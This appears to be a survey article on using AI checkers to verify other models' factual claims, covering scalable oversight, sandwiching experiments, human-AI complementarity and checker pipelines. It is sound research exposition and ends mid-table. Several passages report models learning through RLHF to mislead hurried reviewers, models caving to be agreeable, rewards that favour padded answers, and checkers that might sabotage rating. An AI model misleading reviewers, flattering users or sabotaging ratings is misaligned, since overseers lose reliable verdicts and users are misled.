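# Using AI models to check and correct the factual claims of other AI models

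## The problem of overseeing factual answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they state is false. AI companies pay people to check samples of these answers, and the rest go unchecked unless users check them. Checking gets harder as answers get longer and more technical, so researchers have begun to give part of the work to a second AI model, which looks for evidence, points out likely errors, judges whether a statement is true, or rewrites it. It is still unclear how much the second model adds to what people can do alone, and whether people and AI together can reliably settle hard factual questions.

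A chatbot might write, "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, with about four times as much as blueberries or raspberries." This sentence makes three *claims*, or single statements that can be true or false: that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, that they have about four times as much as blueberries, and that they have about four times as much as raspberries. The third claim is false. To catch it, a *reviewer*, a person who judges whether claims are true, must first notice that "or raspberries" makes a separate claim. An obvious web search then leads to a scientific article that confirms the fourfold difference from blueberries, and a hurried reviewer will stop there and approve the sentence. The same passage of the article gives similar levels for strawberries and raspberries, but it calls the vitamin "ascorbate".

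Even the first claim takes some work to check. Whether strawberries are a "good source" depends on how much of the vitamin they contain and how much a person needs. One official table gives 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams, and an adult needs 40 milligrams a day. The article on berries gives a range of 5 to 50 milligrams, which does not include the official figure, and the claim looks doubtful at the bottom of that range. All this evidence comes from a sample report that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) published in *Human-AI Complementarity* to show the output of a fact-checking model they had built at Google DeepMind.

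Such a model is a *checker*: an AI system that judges the claims of an AI model. A reviewer's or checker's judgment, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", is a *verdict*. Jain and colleagues count a sentence as accurate only if every claim in it is, so one wrong comparison makes the strawberry sentence inaccurate. Researchers score verdicts against a *reference label*, the verdict they treat as correct. For each of 1,918 sentences that Gemini wrote in late 2023 and early 2024, the team used the majority verdict of three people with special training in fact verification. Ordinary online workers who researched the sentences without AI help matched those labels 75.1% of the time. Reference labels are themselves verdicts from people in a better position to judge, and even experts' labels are sometimes wrong.

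### What depends on a verdict

A missed error first harms the user who reads the answer. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students catch invented references, which anyone can look up, but miss flawed reasoning, which takes knowledge of the field to notice. The finding about flawed reasoning is partly inference, because students can hardly report errors they missed. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not help much, because a model may back down just to be agreeable. People may also still follow an assistant that has often been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment on scientific reasoning questions in which an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded participants 61% of the time, even though they had feedback on the right answers. This result is probably near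 the upper end, since comparable studies tend to find changes in agreement of around 10 percentage points.

People's verdicts are also used to train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge sample answers, a second model called a reward model learns to imitate their judgments, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. *R\** is actual correctness, which careful experts without a time limit could establish. *R*<sup>human</sup> is the approval of individual people working under time pressure, and *R*<sup>train</sup> is the reward model's imitation of that approval. Training directly raises only *R*<sup>train</sup>. If reviewers tend to approve wrong answers that come with a confident argument,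 training will unintentionally make the chatbot more likely to produce them.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, to answer questions about long stories, using a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. Reviewers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but reviewers approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

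There are strong reasons to doubt these figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never received the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller repairs, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They re-ran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human reviewing. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive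 to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some evidence that RLHF made two small Llama models more indifferent to truth. The argument from incentives still holds, but the size of the effect in a properly built training run is unknown.

A developer can also replace the human judge with an automatic checker. In one procedure in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model writes eight answers to the same question. An automatic pipeline then extracts the verifiable claims and compares them with stored documents, and the answer with the highest share of correct claims becomes training material. This removes the hurried human reviewer, but it can still reward answers the developer doesn't want. As *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out, an answer can be detailed and factual but irrelevant to the question.

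*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. Amatya and colleagues trained one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five published methods for making models more factual, and none gave a significant overall gain. One of them, FactGRPO, rewards accuracy with the quantity *S*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *S* is the number that evidence supports. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 4/6, or 0.67, while an answer with 16 out of 20 scores 16/21, or 0.76. The longer answer scores higher even though 80% of the claims are supported in both. Of the biographies that the trained model wrote, 36% contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. Amatya and colleagues could run only a tenth of the published training steps for this method, so a full run might have turned out differently,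 but the formula would still favor longer answers with the same share of supported claims.

### Supervising what the reviewer does not understand

Researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*, but they have used the term in two senses. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of using limited human oversight effectively, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Jain and colleagues prefer to call the second problem "amplified oversight", because "scalable" also suggests coping with a large number of inputs.

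Anyone with a search engine can check the strawberry sentence in ten minutes. An intelligent reviewer without expertise in quantum chemistry may be unable to check a claim about it even with a whole afternoon. Many practical cases require both time and expertise. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to determine which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of records.

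In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman asked how people can accurately supervise language models for truthfulness "in domains the humans don't fully understand." Bowman wanted a way to get correct answers from models to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Because the approach keeps human supervision as the source of trust, people must have some way to tell that a model's answer is right. Bowman closed with the doubts that the simplest argument for a true answer might be too complex for any human judge, and that human judgment might have blind spots that no training can remove.

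Evidence on whether such supervision works comes almost entirely from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Sandwiching

An experimenter testing a method for supervising answers that people cannot judge still needs someone to judge whether the method worked. The usual solution is *sandwiching*, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, with a forerunner in 2019 work by Irving and Askell. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The weaker group tries to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result.

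Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs the task well, and experts then assess whether that confidence was justified. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method of supervision and start again. They want a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because once a model surpasses everyone, no experts will be able to report a failure. Their example is whether people with no clinical training can get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

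The non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including textbooks or anything else the experts have already written. Tests of fact-checking are less strict. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind, in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, describes a sandwich with ordinary reviewers at the bottom, an AI fact-checker in the middle and expert fact-checkers on top. The AI fact-checker searches the web, and much of what it finds is expert writing. Bridgers chose factuality partly because the truth of a claim is arguably more objective than a judgment of quality, which makes the scoring easier to trust.

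Bowman and colleagues also relaxed the design in their own trial, in which people chatting with an AI assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did without help. The trial used existing answer keys instead of the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. People supervising a model on questions with no known answer won't have this feedback.

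A successful sandwiching experiment shows that, on a particular task and with a particular model, a procedure enabled people to reach expert verdicts that they could not have reached alone. If the experts contributed nothing to the procedure, it is reasonable to argue that there is no obvious reason for it to fail once models surpass every expert, especially if it has already worked in several fields and with reviewers of differing ability. This argument assumes that the models' errors remain the same in kind. When a model is below expert level, somebody knows that its false claims are false, and often a document contradicts them, but there may be no such document once the model is above that level. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, some participants accepted false claims because the assistant sounded confident and plausible, and the researchers know this only because they had an answer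 key.

Experts' advantage over models, which sandwiching experiments depend on, is also shrinking. Jain and colleagues expect expert reference labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and think researchers may need new ways of making them once experts' verdicts are indistinguishable in quality from an AI's. A related line of research studies how to train strong models with weak reviewers instead of trying to improve the reviewers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses a similar layered setup to test whether a strong model can learn from weak supervision and still perform well where the supervisor is unreliable.

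### Finding, judging and rewriting

Most sandwiching experiments score only whether the final verdict was right, and a verdict can be right by accident. A reviewer who rejects the strawberry sentence because they believe strawberries contain almost no vitamin C is still scored as correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight research has paid far too little attention to whether judges identify the true error, and that without this information we should be less confident that a method will work on other problems.

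Their objection is a reason to distinguish three jobs that people often lump together as "AI fact-checking". A model can find a possible error and write a *critique*, a statement of what is wrong with the answer ("look again at the raspberries"). It can judge the claim and return a verdict such as "inaccurate". Or it can write a *correction*, which replaces the claim with another ("and about as much as raspberries"). A critique may be useful even if it is sometimes mistaken, as long as the reviewer has time to follow it up. A correction has to get the facts right, and it adds a new claim that nobody has checked yet.

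An experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) suggests how much the difference between judging that an answer is wrong and finding the error can matter. The researchers planted errors in AI-written responses and generated simulated user replies. On average, Gemini-3-Flash dealt with the error in 81.7% of cases without any feedback, in 84.9% when the reply said only that the response was wrong, and in 90.9% when the reply indicated what the problem was. In one of the four test categories, the model did worse when told only that the response was wrong than when it received no feedback.

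How much work remains for people depends on what the AI does and who makes the final decision. Under *assistance*, a reviewer sees some of the checker's output before deciding. Under *routing*, which some papers call hybridization, each claim goes to either the AI or a person for the final verdict.

| Arrangement | What the AI supplies | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | A suspected error and the reason for suspecting it | The verdict and any rewriting |
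| Assistance | Evidence, reasoning or a proposed verdict | The final verdict on every claim |
| Routing | Final verdicts on some claims | Final verdicts on the others, and the rule that divides them |
| AI verdicts alone | Final verdicts on all claims | Reference labels and audits of the checker |
| Correction | A replacement for a claim judged false | Approval of the replacement, if anyone reviews it |

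The right-hand column lists people's formal powers. A reviewer who has just read a checker's confident verdict still makes the decision, but may decide differently than they would have alone.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain involved in checking even if AI checkers become more accurate overall. A checker may have weaknesses that a person does not share, and a sufficiently capable one might sabotage the rating process, which would make its own assurances unreliable. Even checkers that seem to work alone depend on people. The Google DeepMind checker learned from demonstrations written by human reviewers, and a separate group of people provided the labels used to score it.

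## What counts as adding value beyond human review

When researchers report that an AI tool helped reviewers, they may mean that people with the tool were more accurate than people without it, or that they were more accurate than the AI alone. They may also mean that both were true, which is called *complementarity*. Many papers report only the comparison with unaided people, which is not enough to show complementarity.

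*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two results from Cabrera and colleagues that show why it matters whether people using an AI are compared with people alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. Seeing the predictions raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points but left them less accurate than the AI alone. On classifying pictures of birds, with the same design and an AI that was also 73% accurate, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, which was better than either alone. If they had scored 78% with the AI, they would have beaten the AI but done worse than without it.

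*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than unaided people, a person can outperform them by always following its advice, which raises the question of why the person is involved. There can be good reasons, such as a law that requires a human decision or the need to guard against a checker that cannot be trusted. In those cases, the useful comparison is between people with the AI and people without it, but it cannot show that people improve on the AI's verdicts.

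### The arithmetic of combining verdicts

Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of claims, and *c* is the share on which the AI is wrong and the person is right. Perfect routing, which sends every claim to a party that will judge it correctly whenever there is one, reaches an accuracy of *a* + *c*. In an invented example with 1,000 claims, the AI is right on 900, people are right on 800, and both are wrong on 60:

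| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Here *a* is 90% and *c* is 4%, so the ceiling is 94%. The ceiling depends heavily on how much the errors overlap. If the AI and people erred independently, both would be wrong on only 20 claims, and the ceiling would be 98%. If people were wrong on every claim that the AI got wrong, the ceiling would be 90%, and routing could not improve on the AI's verdicts.

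A real router doesn't know who will be right. It sends some share *s* of the claims to people, and the AI's accuracy then changes by

*s* × (human accuracy on that share − AI accuracy on that share).

Suppose the router sends people the 100 claims on which the AI is least confident, a tenth of all claims, and on these the AI is right 60% of the time and people 75%. Overall accuracy rises by 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 percentage points, which is close to the gain Jain and colleagues measured with a router of this kind. People can therefore improve accuracy even though they are less accurate than the AI overall. But sending them the wrong claims lowers it. If people had the final say on all 180 claims where they and the AI disagree, they would be right on 40 and wrong on the 140 that the AI had right, and accuracy would fall to 80%.

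Following whichever party is more confident, the human or the AI, can be less accurate than relying on either one alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning both parties' stated probabilities into a verdict will, on some problems, do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always follows the same one. The rule can make an exception only when the other party is completely certain. This holds even if both parties are perfectly calibrated, meaning that claims they call 90% likely to be true are true 90% of the time.

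A router that uses the verdict of whichever party is more confident can score lower than either party alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. In an invented example, an AI and a human reviewer judge 13 claims. Both give nine of them a 90% chance of being true, and all nine are true. Both give two others a one-in-three chance, and one of these is true. The last two claims are false. The AI gives one of them 90% and the reviewer gives it one in three, and their ratings are reversed on the other. Each party has rated ten claims at 90%, of which nine are true, and three at one in three, of which one is true, so both are perfectly calibrated. Each is right on 11 claims. The router accepts the 90% rating on both disputed claims, so it gets both wrong and is right on only 10. To avoid this, a designer needs data on how the two parties' verdicts jointly relate to the truth, which means testing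 the router on claims with reference labels.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, compared the ceiling with what people achieved, using data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. The 1,621 participants worked either alone or with an AI that showed its answer, confidence and explanation before they responded. The AI was a fixed classifier, not a chatbot.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Perfect routing |
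|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| Judging the sentiment of beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| Logic questions from a law school admission test | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% |

People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but they captured only 21 to 38% of the available gain over the better party. The AI got 23 of the 120 questions wrong, and on each of those, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the logic test's 20 questions as a sample from a larger set, they could no longer conclude that the combination beats the better party on that test.

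The ceiling applies to choosing between two finished verdicts, and people who talk a problem through with an AI can exceed it. Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People scored 55.5% alone, GPT-4o scored 71% alone, and people working with GPT-4o beat both scores. On questions that the person and the AI would probably each have got wrong alone, the combination was 4.6 points more accurate than the better of the two. This is evidence for complementarity with a chatbot, but it may not carry over to checking facts. The AI was tested alone with a standard prompt, so people may partly have gained by asking better questions. People can also work through a math problem with help and see that the answer follows, but they usually have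 to look up an unfamiliar fact.

### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The comparison with people alone showed signs of publication bias, so 0.64 may be somewhat too high.

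The average combines two kinds of experiment with very different results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, combinations did worse by 0.27 on tasks where people chose from fixed options and better by 0.19 on creative tasks, although the gain on creative tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

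Fact-checking is at a disadvantage because the reviewer chooses between fixed verdicts and because the AI is often more accurate than the reviewer. For example, the checker that Jain and colleagues built was already more accurate than ordinary online workers.

These results may not apply to today's chatbots, because most of the experiments used older AI systems. *Confirmation bias* notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which made the trend look encouraging. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI only. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results, yielding 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying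 experiments.

The newer analysis largely answers the objection about older technology, but it has weaknesses. Only 54 of its 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The team checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Because the analysis is restricted to peer-reviewed work, few of the models can be as capable as those of late 2026. Still, if combinations of people and AI do worse when the AI is the stronger of the two, better models alone are unlikely to fix the problem. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work came closer to complementarity, but the comparison was exploratory and cannot show that the division was the cause.

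Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people had little chance to discover when the AI was wrong. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty around this figure includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

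If Berger and colleagues are right, the discouraging average is partly due to how researchers set up their experiments. In that case, reviewers might do better after practicing on claims with known answers, although practicing on easy claims may mislead them about when to trust the AI on harder ones.

An AI can also complement people without anyone looking at its output. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic patient cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors.

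### Reliable verification

A user who reads an approved claim wants to know how likely it is to be false, which can't be determined from complementarity or average accuracy. *Reliable verification* means that the rate of false claims among those accepted is low and known. The acceptable rate depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong comparison of berries.

In another invented example, a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and three checkers judge them:

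| Checker | False claims caught | True claims rejected | Accuracy | False claims among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% | 10% |
| Lenient | 40 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 92% | 6.4% |
| Strict | 95 of 100 | 75 of 900 | 92% | 0.6% |

The lenient and strict checkers are equally accurate, but the lenient one lets through twelve times as many false claims. Real checkers may also be lenient. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models judged true claims correctly more often than false ones.

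The rate also depends on the *base rate*, the share of claims that are false before anyone checks them. If *f* is the base rate, *d* the share of false claims that the checker catches, and *r* the share of true claims that it accepts, then the share of false claims among those accepted is

*f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)*r*].

On harder questions, where 40% of the claims are false, the lenient checker's rate rises from 6.4% to 29% and the strict one's from 0.6% to 3.5%, even if both tell true claims from false ones exactly as well as before. Base rates vary widely. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the newest models from four leading companies in October 2026, on the fairly easy task of summarizing a given document.

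A weak checker can look reliable when few of the claims it checks are false. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer questions about heart treatment and GPT-4.1-mini check the claims against the official guidelines. A physician then reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the AI's verdicts, and the team estimated from this sample that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7%). Yet a single run of the checker caught only 36 to 41% of the errors that the physician had confirmed among flagged claims. The error rate among accepted claims was low mainly because most claims were true before checking. Adding the errors the checker flagged to the estimated number it missed gives a base rate of about 5%. Checking therefore lowered the rate of false claims only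 from about 5% to 3%.

A checker's warnings are also less useful to reviewers when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI models spot invented or garbled references in scientific papers. Without search tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the false references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. If 20 of 1,000 references were false, the model would flag about 10 of them and 49 real ones, so only about 16% of its warnings would be right.

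*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using human-labeled examples to estimate separately how often an AI judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that developers need a specific justification for applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another model's answers.

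Measuring a low rate also takes a lot of expert work. If experts find no false claims in a random sample of 100 accepted ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300 with no false claims. The experts must also be able to recognize false claims. If they make the same mistakes as the checker, the measured rate will be too low.

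## How an AI fact-checker reaches a verdict

Most AI checkers split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each claim and judge whether the evidence supports it. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake usually carries through to the verdict. The strawberry sentence, which is right about blueberries and wrong about raspberries, shows how this can happen.

### From sentence to verdict

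The checker begins by splitting the sentence into claims. If it keeps the two comparisons together, it may accept both based only on evidence about blueberries. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found models accepting multi-part claims on partial evidence. The splitting model can also drop a "not", a quantity or a date, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) warns that this may change the meaning. The model may also correct an error while paraphrasing, so that the checker approves a claim the chatbot never made. The checker in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) copies claims word for word to prevent this.

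How often splitting an answer into claims fails depends on whether failures include claims that are faithful to the answer but useless to a checker. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without context. In *FaStfact* (2025), Wan, Tan and colleagues applied a stricter standard to SAFE, a Google DeepMind checker from 2024. They found 39 faults among the 57 claims it had extracted from one answer, including claims that repeated others or stated nothing checkable. This was a single answer, but in *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators preferred SAFE's claims to a rival method's in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

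After splitting, the third claim may read "about four times as much as raspberries", and the checker has to restore the missing context: "Strawberries have about four times as much vitamin C as raspberries." This takes interpretation because the sentence doesn't specify whether it compares equal weights or single berries. A strawberry is much heavier than a raspberry, so the two readings may lead to different verdicts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating claims and restoring their context. Its method does not solve the related problem of half-truths, where the evidence supports a claim but missing context would overturn it.

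The checker then writes search queries. A query that repeats the claim will tend to find pages about the well-known comparison with blueberries, and one without the word "ascorbate" may miss the raspberry figures. More queries don't necessarily help. SAFE makes five per claim by default, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these queries returned the same results.

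The checker selects passages to read from the pages it retrieves. Many checkers read only the snippet under each search result, which is 20 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Wan and colleagues point out that a snippet often fails to settle a claim that the full page would settle. A snippet from the berry article could easily end before the part about raspberries. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting a claim helps only when the checker finds evidence for each part and judges each part reliably, and that splitting can otherwise make verdicts worse. This might explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting is useful.

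Next, a model compares the claim with the selected passages. It may fail to recognize ascorbate as vitamin C, or accept a claim because the right number appears somewhere in the text. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found the second problem in scientific papers written by AI agents. The agents' files contained nearly all the numbers in the papers, so a checker that only looked for each number accepted almost everything, including numbers that belonged to a different result.

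If the passages don't settle the claim, the checker should abstain with a verdict such as "not enough information". Readers can easily mistake an abstention for a finding that the claim is false. *Beyond fabrication* also tested a stricter checker that traced each number to the result it was supposed to describe. Most of the claims this checker could not certify were traceable after all.

### FActScore and SAFE

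*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made the process standard. Three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people. Annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. An answer's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports. ChatGPT averaged 58%. Min and colleagues scored atomic facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

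Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version. Its best variants came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. A score can be this close even when many verdicts are wrong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average. Labeling ChatGPT's facts at random would have given a score of 50%, only 8 points from the human result. As a checker, ChatGPT judged single facts better than a small Llama model did, but its overall scores were often further off because it erred mostly by accepting unsupported facts, so fewer of its errors cancelled out.

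SAFE, which Wei and colleagues presented in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also adds steps to make each claim understandable on its own and remove irrelevant claims. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 72% of 16,011 facts. Those labels came from the FActScore project, whose annotators checked facts against Wikipedia alone, so SAFE's verdict could count as a disagreement when it found support elsewhere on the web.

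Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction. Three people with full internet access labeled 786 facts from biographies, and SAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 84.5%, against 70.0% for FActScore. FActScore did worse mainly because it consulted a single Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which the page on the film supported but the page on Flaherty did not. For each answer, SAFE's wider search took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents.

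Researchers still use the basic process, sometimes to produce training data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses it for this purpose, but with a different prompt for splitting text into claims, because FActScore's prompt works poorly outside biographies.

### Supported by a source, or true

Min and colleagues deliberately asked whether a given source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true, because sources disagree and users trust different ones. For example, a checker that reads only the article on berries would reject the official figure for vitamin C in strawberries, because that figure lies outside the article's range.

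The source can also be wrong. In one case that Min and colleagues examined, Wikipedia text said a film had won its director "various" awards for debut directors, but a table on Wikipedia correctly listed only one. A checker that retrieved only the text would have accepted the false claim.

A correct source can also mislead a checker that sees only part of it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that reported that an archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. The search had matched 4,772, but the tool displayed only the first 20. Three AI verifiers rejected the answer when the tool's output included a clear notice that the list was incomplete. Without such a notice, the false answer would agree with everything a verifier could see.

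### Agentic checkers

FActScore and SAFE put every claim through the same steps. In an *agentic* checker, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Two examples are DeepFact (2026), which checks long research reports, and *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). EAVer groups claims about the same person, thing or event and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches and writes a short summary of the evidence, which it can reuse for related claims. The Google DeepMind checker of 2025 learned from human demonstrations, while EAVer learned from 1,447 demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.8, which could see the reference labels while writing the demonstrations.

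Zheng and colleagues measured how often each checker accepted claims whose reference label was "unsupported". They used the collection from *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) and Wan and colleagues' human-labeled collection. In this comparison, FActScore and SAFE ran on GPT-4.1, and EAVer ran on the small open model Qwen3-8B.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted, VeriFastScore data | Unsupported claims accepted, human-labeled data |
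|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without search | 0 | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

EAVer does far better than the same model without training and needs few searches, but it still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. The human-labeled data are the better guide to its errors, because the labels in the VeriFastScore data come from an earlier automatic checker and record whether the evidence it retrieved supports a claim. Some apparent errors may therefore be true claims for which that checker found no support. Both columns also leave out claims that a checker failed to extract. The comparison includes no frontier model that searches the way EAVer does, so it can't show how well the strongest models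 of late 2026 would do as agentic checkers.

EAVer's confidence ratings are an imperfect guide to when it should search. On the VeriFastScore data, it was right on 85.1% of the claims it rated high, 67.3% of those it rated medium and 80.4% of those it rated low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often sound familiar and lead to vague queries. A search to check "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to misread.

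### Finding the evidence and using it

You can't tell from an error rate whether a checker missed the evidence or misjudged it. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports significant discrepancies, across 16 models, between accuracy on verdicts alone and performance over the whole process.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces evidence through an AI fact-checker to find where errors occur. The study used 293 claims from public test collections: 193 about material in Wikipedia, from FEVER and its deliberately tricky successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. The 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 read up to eight passages per claim and gave a verdict. Because the collections record which evidence the annotators used, the team could check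 whether that evidence reached the model.

In the first condition, the checker searched small stores that held only the annotators' evidence. A single search found all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC. In the second condition, the checker searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, and the archived web pages collected for each AVeriTeC claim. Accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The table shows the checker's errors on the 228 claims by type.

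| What happened | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The store lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed evidence in the store | 0 | 28 |
| The checker found the evidence but left some out of the selected passages | 2 | 3 |
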